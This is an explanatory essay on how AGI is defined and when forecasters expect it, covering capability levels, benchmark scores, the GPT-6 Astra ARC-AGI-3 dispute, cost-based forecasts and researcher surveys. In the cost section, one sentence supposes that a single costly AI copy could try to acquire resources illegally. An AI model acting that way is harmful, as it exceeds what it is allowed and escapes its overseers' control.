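The same critic thinks Alexander was too quick to dismiss Yudkowsky, who had predicted that some new method would make the calculations obsolete. Since 2024, models have improved a great deal by reasoning for longer before they answer, which uses compute when the model runs instead of during training. GPT-4 took nearly seventy times as much training compute as GPT-3, but GPT-5 took only two or three times as much as GPT-4. Alexander regards the change as real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant agreed with him, arguing that longer reasoning soon makes a model cost more than hiring a person.

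## When does AGI arrive if it is defined by what a system can do?

Someone who defines AGI by what a system can do has to decide which tasks count and how well a system must do them, but doesn't need to estimate the brain's FLOP/s or extrapolate chip prices. People have made these choices so differently that their dates for AGI range from 2023 to the middle of the century.

### Levels of AGI

The 2023 date comes from two computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that year that the best language models were already AGI. They considered the models general enough because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues, all of Google DeepMind, agreed that generality matters but thought a system must also perform well. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics but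 often gets it wrong would not qualify.

They therefore rate each system twice, for the range of tasks it can do and for how well it does them compared with people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs (Mechanical Turk) |
| 1. Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
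| 2. Competent | Top 50% of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentages compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so their overall rating was Emerging.

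The levels help explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in effect counted Emerging systems as AGI. Legg's machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do would be Competent, and OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is closer to Virtuoso.

None of the levels depends on hardware or on how a system works inside. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. Scientists have no agreed way to check whether a machine is conscious, so a definition of AGI that required consciousness would be unusable. Morris and colleagues also object to requiring that an AGI resemble the brain, because recent systems have succeeded without doing so. The same objection counts against a FLOP/s threshold. They allow that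 definitions might one day refer to internal processes, if researchers get better at working out what happens inside a network.

They also leave out physical tasks, though they require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. A system only has to be capable of the work, so if it could practise law as well as a typical lawyer but no court allowed it to, its legal skill would still count.

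"Levels of AGI" gives no date for Competent AGI. Its levels can't settle whether Competent AGI has arrived since the paper was published, because the paper doesn't choose the tasks to test, which it considers too complex a job for one paper. It also doesn't specify what share of the tasks a system has to pass, except that it should be very high and probably less than 100%. It is easier to show that a system is not AGI, because you only have to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

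### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies the tasks. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing claims about language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

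The list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and analysing which scores were correlated. Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
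| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Summarize a draft the user showed it yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognize a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
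| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points are for vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and most of the rest are for reasoning and mathematics.

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from the people who use it. Developers compensate by giving it long records of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions" and say this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

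The speed score consists of ten timed tests worth one point each. Both models passed the reading, writing and arithmetic tests but scored zero on the other seven, which include scanning a picture for a target, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. So whether GPT-5 thinks at human speed depends on the task. Speed makes up only a tenth of the total score, so a system that failed every speed test could in principle still score 90%.

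Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, making it much less useful than its score suggests. They recommend publishing all ten scores and accept that others might reasonably weight the abilities differently.

#### From a score to a date

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the score's 33 authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His threshold avoids the amnesia problem, because a model that loses fewer than five points in total can't have scored zero on any ability.

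His forecast depends on a judgment about how hard each gap will be to close. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025. The human average is 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close gaps like this one. They are similarly hopeful about hallucinations, or invented facts. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in one test, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggests the problem can be solved. Models made less progress at judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, and the best did only slightly better than chance.

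They think long-term memory needs a breakthrough, but only one about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. This is the weakest part of the forecast. The total score rose by about a point a month in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would pass 95% in the autumn of 2028, close to Khoja's median. But none of that gain came from memory storage, so there is no trend to extrapolate for the ability that may be the bottleneck.

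In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his dates. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores on their website, so their figures don't yet show whether his added confidence was justified.

Psychologists designed these tests for people, and Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that such tests might not be valid for computers. For example, Khoja and Hiscott write that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, the best models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when given the same puzzles in words. Someone who tested them only with pictures might conclude that they reason badly, when their main problem is probably interpreting images. An engineer also found that enlarging a set of logic puzzles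 without changing their logic, which people would hardly notice, made models much worse at them.

### Measuring tasks by the time an expert needs

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested replacing the single threshold with a scale. He defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task.

A one-second AGI would recognize objects in pictures and answer trivia questions better than experts given a second for each. A one-hour AGI would have to beat experts given an hour at taking exams, writing short articles and doing most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. For a one-month AGI, the tasks would include writing an operating system and founding a startup. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because people can nearly always divide a longer project into parts that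 don't require knowing the whole. When he published the idea, he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

He expected progress along the scale to be hard partly because language models drift further from anything in their training as a task goes on. He also relied on Cotra's argument that training for long tasks takes far more compute.

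Ngo's definition allows the AI to work more slowly than humans, because the time limit applies only to the experts it is compared with. In the definition, t measures how big a task is, so a one-hour AGI could take all night on a task that experts are given an hour to do. Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he thinks the difficulty lies in being able to do a task at all. He expects that a system that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's compute to do it.

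Anyone who also wants human speed could require the AI to finish within t. This would make the shortest tasks difficult. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra takes almost six minutes to start answering, so it would not qualify as a one-minute AGI however good its answers were. Even its lowest setting is too slow for a one-second AGI.

### What forecasters are asked to predict

Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive. Each requires a single system to pass four tests, including a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

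| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, and judges determined to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average over a large set of academic subjects, and at least 75% in each |
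| Exam | Top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Practical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |
| Median date, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The model car requires a robot, which presumably explains part of the four-year difference. The definitions in Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. both leave out physical skills, so a system could meet them years before it met the second Metaculus definition.

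The easier question requires that the system have seen fewer than ten SAT exams during training, which is difficult to arrange for a model that learns from a large part of the web. The condition is meant to stop a system from memorizing the answers, but it could also disqualify a model that is excellent at SAT mathematics. The August 2028 date is therefore partly a forecast of when somebody will choose to train and test a system in the prescribed way.

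The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar for the panel of experts it surveyed in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires an AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outdid the best lawyers and programmers but was a mediocre therapist would not qualify.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%.

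The medians of 2028, 2032 and 2050 are for different questions, so someone could believe all three without contradiction. An AI that can fool a judge in conversation and explore a video game might need another two decades to surpass nearly every professional in every office job. All three medians predate September 2026, when several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

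OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as predicting that people would look back and date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman reshared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to Astra, the model before it or the one after. It is hard to say what the threshold for AGI could be if we can't use it to tell which of three models crossed it.

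Much of the argument was about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that it consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. Knowing many facts helps little, which makes the benchmark a better test of general ability than most exams.

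OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, also recorded a score of 62.7%. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that where Astra succeeded with both harnesses, it was about 3.66 times faster with the adapter.

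OpenAI had made the case for its harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained between moves. OpenAI's objection to discarding that reasoning is reasonable, since human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

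The higher figure seems more relevant to whether Astra is AGI, because a capability definition applies to the whole system, including its software. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it the best model they had ever tested and said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that it had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

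Yet ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Unlike a job or a friendship, the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result and there is a definite goal to find. The action count also excludes thinking time between moves, so matching people on this measure doesn't show that Astra plays at human speed.

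Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, raised a similar objection. He was impressed that Astra writes out the rules of each game as compact symbolic notes, and felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he wanted to know how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, where nobody can check the answer automatically.

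Marcus was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Huang's post gave figures only for hardware. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units used to train Astra and another 400,000 chips on the way. Marcus estimated that Astra met one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Diario TI notes that this list is a proposal, not an accepted standard, so the strength of his verdict depends on how sound the list is.

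Sceptics' examples can also go out of date quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?* that leading models couldn't finish a Pokémon game made for children. By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Todd's other examples, doing original research and leading a company, are harder to dismiss.

The dispute was no closer to resolution in late October. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not reported a result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work, and that it was unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

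### Are tests of ability any better than counting FLOP/s?

The compute definition would count a supercomputer with human-level compute as AGI even if it only forecast rain. Definitions based on ability avoid this problem, but tests of ability have other weaknesses, some of which resemble those of the compute definition.

One problem with defining AGI by what a system can do is that tests stop being useful once systems pass them. Passing the Turing test was the best-known goal in AI for most of a century, but when GPT-4.5 clearly passed one in 2025, it barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. ARC-AGI-3 was useful for a much shorter time. In late July 2026, OpenAI was still explaining why its model did so badly on the test, and five weeks later it announced a score of 99.9%.

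When a system passes a test of intelligence, people tend to replace the test with a harder one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we do this to preserve our belief that humans are special. He is probably partly right, but changing the test can also be justified. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence because people assumed that anything able to play it well would be able to do much else. Deep Blue disproved that assumption, so it was reasonable to stop using chess. This justification gets weaker each time a test is replaced, and it would no longer hold if a system kept passing new tests of every kind people could think of.

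Morris and colleagues in effect build this into their definition. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, while the standard, such as the median skilled adult, stays the same. Metaculus instead fixes its tests in advance, so nobody can accuse it of moving the threshold, but it can't replace a test that turns out to be a poor one. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s have also changed, by far more, and no experiment available today can show which is right, whereas we can at least find out whether a system passes a particular test.

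A more awkward problem is that few people would pass. By definition, three-quarters of students are not in the top quarter for SAT mathematics. Most adults can't solve interview-level programming problems. In 2022 Marcus proposed tests for AGI that included writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The general knowledge questions of Hendrycks and colleagues cover the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. They say that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything they test, rather than just a college degree. No one is a 90th-percentile professional in every office job. If ordinary people are generally intelligent, these definitions require more than general intelligence.

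A possible answer is that people could learn most of these things if they had to. Someone who can't program can take a course, practise for a year and remember what they learned. On this view, the essential ability is learning. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, made it central to his 2015 definition of AGI as AI that isn't specialized for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of them as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 tests brief learning within a single game. Hendrycks and colleagues test lasting learning under long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. A definition based on learning would include nearly every human being but would have excluded GPT-5, despite its far broader knowledge.

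The choice of test could also have legal consequences. Scientific American reports that Microsoft has special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. Under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify that declaration. The panel would have to decide what counts as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and it could not do so from a perfect score on a set of puzzle games.

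## When does AGI arrive if it is defined by cost or by economic change?

Tests of ability usually don't take price into account. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost $19,000, and it would have earned the same score if it had cost $19 million. Price matters to an employer who wants to replace a worker, so some definitions of AGI require the machine to be as cheap as a person as well as capable. Others are based on economic change rather than on the machine itself. These definitions usually give later dates than tests of ability. But in surveys of AI researchers, the wording of a question can also move a date by decades, even when its meaning hardly changes.

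### At any cost, or at human cost

AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives two common meanings of "human-level AI". It can mean AI that reproduces what a human does at any cost and speed, or AI that can replace a human because it is just as cheap and works in the same situations. One of the page's examples is an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, which would meet only the first definition.

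Suppose that somebody builds this system and that it does everything as well as a competent office worker. If cost doesn't matter, AGI has arrived. Running day and night, the system costs:

$10 billion ÷ 8,760 hours = about $1.14 million per hour

The same system costs about 46,000 times as much as a worker who costs $25 an hour, so it fails the human-cost definition. How long it keeps failing depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. The table uses the long-run trend and the slower trend that AI Impacts found later.

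| Time for prices to fall tenfold | Wait until the system costs $25 an hour |
|---|---|
| 4 years (long-run trend) | 19 years |
| 10 years (slower trend) | 47 years |
| 16 years (slower trend) | 75 years |

Better algorithms would shorten the wait by reducing the compute the system needs. AI Impacts considers the length of the wait hard to predict. Few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short wait. But some cost far more, and an early human-level AI might also be much slower than a person.

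Which definition of AGI we need depends on what worries us. A single copy, however expensive, is enough to alarm the public or to try to acquire resources illegally. But the AI has to be about as cheap as a human to put people out of work or make the economy grow very fast.

A definition based on replacing people also has to set a standard of quality. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If those machines don't count as human-level, AI could replace everybody without ever reaching human level. But if they count because customers prefer them, it is hard to limit what else counts, because some companies would pay more for a microscope than for an employee, even though a microscope isn't intelligent.

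### Less than 1% by 2043

Defining AGI partly by cost can make a forecast much more pessimistic, as in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

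The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at "roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, which has to cover computing, a share of training costs and a robot body if the job needs one. They also required the systems to be in use on a large scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote best-selling books would not qualify if it needed too much computing power.

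They listed ten things that have to happen, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones happen, and multiplied.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots become common | 60% | 2.3% |
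| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is 0.4%. They are much more optimistic about AGI merely being possible, and give a 60% chance that the algorithms will exist by 2043. They think even cheap, widespread AGI is rather likely by 2100.

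#### Why they expect AGI to be expensive

The condition on running costs lowers the product more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about 100,000 times the 10^15 to 10^16 that Cotra used. They multiply by 1,000 because a real neuron is more complicated than an artificial one. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron that fires once a second still has to keep working out whether to fire. They assumed that an H100 did about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and that large buyers could have one for $2.50 an hour. A machine that matched their lower figure for the brain would therefore have cost:

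10^20 ÷ 10^15 × $2.50 = $250,000 per hour

This is 10,000 times their limit, and their higher figure gives $2.5 million an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't assume that an AGI would need as much compute as a brain. Early designs might waste compute, but a machine could also skip much of what a brain does. A call-centre worker's brain also supports a sense of smell and athletic reflexes, which an AI doing the same job wouldn't need. They therefore assigned a 10% probability to each of ten compute requirements, spaced a factor of ten apart, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 FLOP/s or more.

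They then estimated how much more computing a dollar would buy, in time for manufacturers to produce the chips in large numbers by 2043.

| Improvement on 2023 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| About 10 times | 50% |
| About 100 times | 40% |
| About 1,000 times | 6% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% |

Together the two sets of guesses give a 16% chance of AGI for less than $25 an hour. More than 90% of that chance comes from cases where AGI needs 10^17 FLOP/s or less. Cheaper chips can't bring the larger designs under $25 an hour, partly because of the cost of electricity. A system that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would use about a million H100s, and electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour.

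This part of the forecast therefore depends on how much compute AGI needs, and Carlsmith's figures for the brain would reverse it. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, an H100 could have run an AGI for $2.50 an hour in 2023. Raising the 16% to 100% increases the final answer from 0.4% to 2.5%. A small compute requirement would also make it easier to produce enough chips, and raising the 46% for that condition to 100% as well gives 5.4%. The forecast's other eight conditions therefore keep the probability low even if a brain's worth of compute is already cheap.

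One of those conditions concerns human speed. People take 20 to 30 years to become chemists or lawyers, and they spend much of that time on practice in which each attempt builds on the last. Faster hardware doesn't help much when the practice happens in the physical world. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can. An AGI that learned at a human pace, on hardware available only shortly before 2043, might not be a qualified chemist until 2073. To avoid the delay, developers would need realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies of the AGI that share what they learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think developers probably won't achieve this in time.

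#### Is it fair to multiply ten probabilities?

If ten conditions each have an 80% chance, the product is 11%, and at 90% each it is still only 35%. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many stages, giving each one a modest probability, and getting a tiny product almost regardless of what the event is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think such a method is fair if the author avoids two mistakes.

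One mistake is to estimate each probability as if the earlier conditions had not been met. If somebody had just invented AGI, investors would fund chip factories and power stations much faster than they do now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They also raised their estimates of the probability of war and regulation, because governments would have more reason to fear AGI if it were close.

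The other mistake is to require something unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept their conditions general, so that no single kind of algorithm or training method has to succeed. Some conditions come directly from the contest's definition. The forecast has to include robots, for example, because AI that did all office work cheaply but couldn't fix a pipe would not do nearly all valuable tasks.

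Timing is a harder problem for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method. Their probabilities for war, pandemics and depressions cover about twenty years, but these events can derail AGI only if they happen before it is in wide use. If cheap AGI were widespread by 2033, a war in 2040 would come too late to prevent it. Someone who expects AGI to arrive early, if at all, should therefore assign lower probabilities to these derailments. But even removing all five possible derailments raises their estimate only to about 1%, so this objection can't explain most of the gap between their estimate and those of the contest's judges.

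#### What has happened to the hardware since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that the computing a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year, which would roughly double it by 2026. The construction cost of Colossus 2 is about $1.20 an hour for each H100-equivalent, and a reasonable guess for the rent is $3. Compared with their figure of $2.50, this is somewhere between a twofold improvement and none, so their price forecast has held up, though it may have been slightly optimistic.

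Colossus 2 alone could now supply 10^21 FLOP/s, the top of their range for the brain. That takes a million H100-equivalents, which cost $1.2 million an hour at $1.20 each per hour. By their estimate, then, developers already have the hardware for AGI at any cost, but the hardware would have to be almost 50,000 times cheaper for AGI at human cost.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probabilities evenly, which gave only a 10% chance that AGI would need 10^16 FLOP/s or less. Evidence since 2023 suggests that this is probably too low. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of that amount, to write faster than a person. Nobody has shown that it is an AGI, and an AGI might need far more compute. But it shows that a system can do a lot of useful intellectual work with a tiny fraction of the compute that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain uses.

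### Every task or every job?

The largest surveys of AI researchers also include cost in their main definition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted a survey in autumn 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked in two ways when human-level AI would arrive.

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

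In every survey of the series, the combined forecasts put full automation decades later than HLMI. Yet the two should arrive at nearly the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and explaining the risks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would be left of the job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

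| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 figure for full automation, 122 years, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the answers of 352 researchers. The 2024 results come from Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

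The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is the clearest evidence that a question's wording changes the dates people give for AGI. The survey's two groups came from the same population, answered in the same months, and were large (1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for full automation), so differences in what the researchers knew about AI can hardly explain the gap. The dates from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are also about two decades apart, but that difference could come from their definitions or from the people they asked.

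#### What the gap doesn't prove

If machines mastering every task and machines mastering every job are nearly the same event, the gap can't mean that researchers expect the first around 2047 and the second around 2116, as is often assumed. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they list several other differences between the two sets of questions.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the full-automation group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The full-automation group also first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. People may also have pictured more physical work when they thought about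 jobs, or estimated when employers would automate jobs rather than when they could, despite the instruction about feasibility.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favour the explanation that people underestimate how hard a job is to automate when they don't know its details. They point out that in 2016, AI researchers expected machines to take longer to do AI research, the job they knew best, than to do all human tasks. This makes no sense, because AI research is a human task. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right, the later dates may be better considered, but the survey can't show that those dates are more accurate.

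Grace and colleagues found a smaller effect from how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. They gave half the researchers fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. This half put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half received fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and gave a probability for each. Their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights the two halves equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

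*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning the answers into one date also takes some judgment, because an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. These choices matter most for distant dates. If a researcher gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, a 50% date 93 years ahead, such as 2116, depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the last answer.

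These effects make it risky to treat either date as what researchers believe. They probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, so their answer depends partly on what the question made them think about.

#### The survey published in 2026

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the organizers still couldn't explain the gap between tasks and jobs. They also warned that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find names for the survey.

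The trend across the surveys is easier to interpret than any single date because each survey used almost the same questions. The predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. This is some evidence against the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The newest answers are from 2024, so they don't reflect anything AI systems have done since.

### Defining AGI by work or by profit

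OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. Measuring work by wages instead of hours would give more weight to surgeons and less to cleaners, so a system could meet the definition by one measure but not the other.

The definition also needs a reference year, because automation changes which work is most valuable. Most people in 1800 worked on farms. Machines now do most of that work, food has become cheap, and the most valuable work is outside farming. If AI made legal advice almost free, legal advice would likewise shrink as a share of the economy, and work that only people could do would grow. A system might therefore do most of the work that was valuable in 2025 without ever doing most of the work that is valuable in its own time.

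Profit is easier to measure, but it has little to do with intelligence. According to press reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as reached once OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about that much profit in 2024, largely from advertising. Conversely, if several companies built AGI at about the same time, competition might keep all their profits low. An independent panel now has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and unlike a profit threshold, it can take into account what a system does.

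### Waiting for the economy to change

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 article by Karnofsky. Cotra and other forecasters measure that change by whether economic growth becomes about ten times faster. The world economy grows about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three.

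This definition doesn't require general intelligence. A system that could only do scientific research might speed up growth enough to qualify, while a system that could do any job would not qualify if governments banned it from workplaces. "Transformative AI" therefore differs from the "transformative AGI" of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which has to do nearly all valuable tasks at human-level cost.

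Economic growth is also a late and noisy signal of AGI. The American economy grew by about 6% in 2021 because it was recovering from the pandemic. A careful forecaster therefore waits for several years of unusual growth in a row, and by then the AI responsible will have been in use for years.

#### Erdil and Barnett

Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, debated in 2025 when economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Erdil specified that growth would have to stay above that level for several consecutive years. His median estimate was about 2055 to 2060, and Barnett's was about 2035 to 2040.

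Barnett's date for 30% growth was later, around 2045. He assumed a human-level system might need about 10^15 FLOP/s to run, and he put the chance of 30% growth at only about 70% to 80% even if such systems existed. So he didn't think a brain's worth of compute would guarantee an economic transformation, even with the right software.

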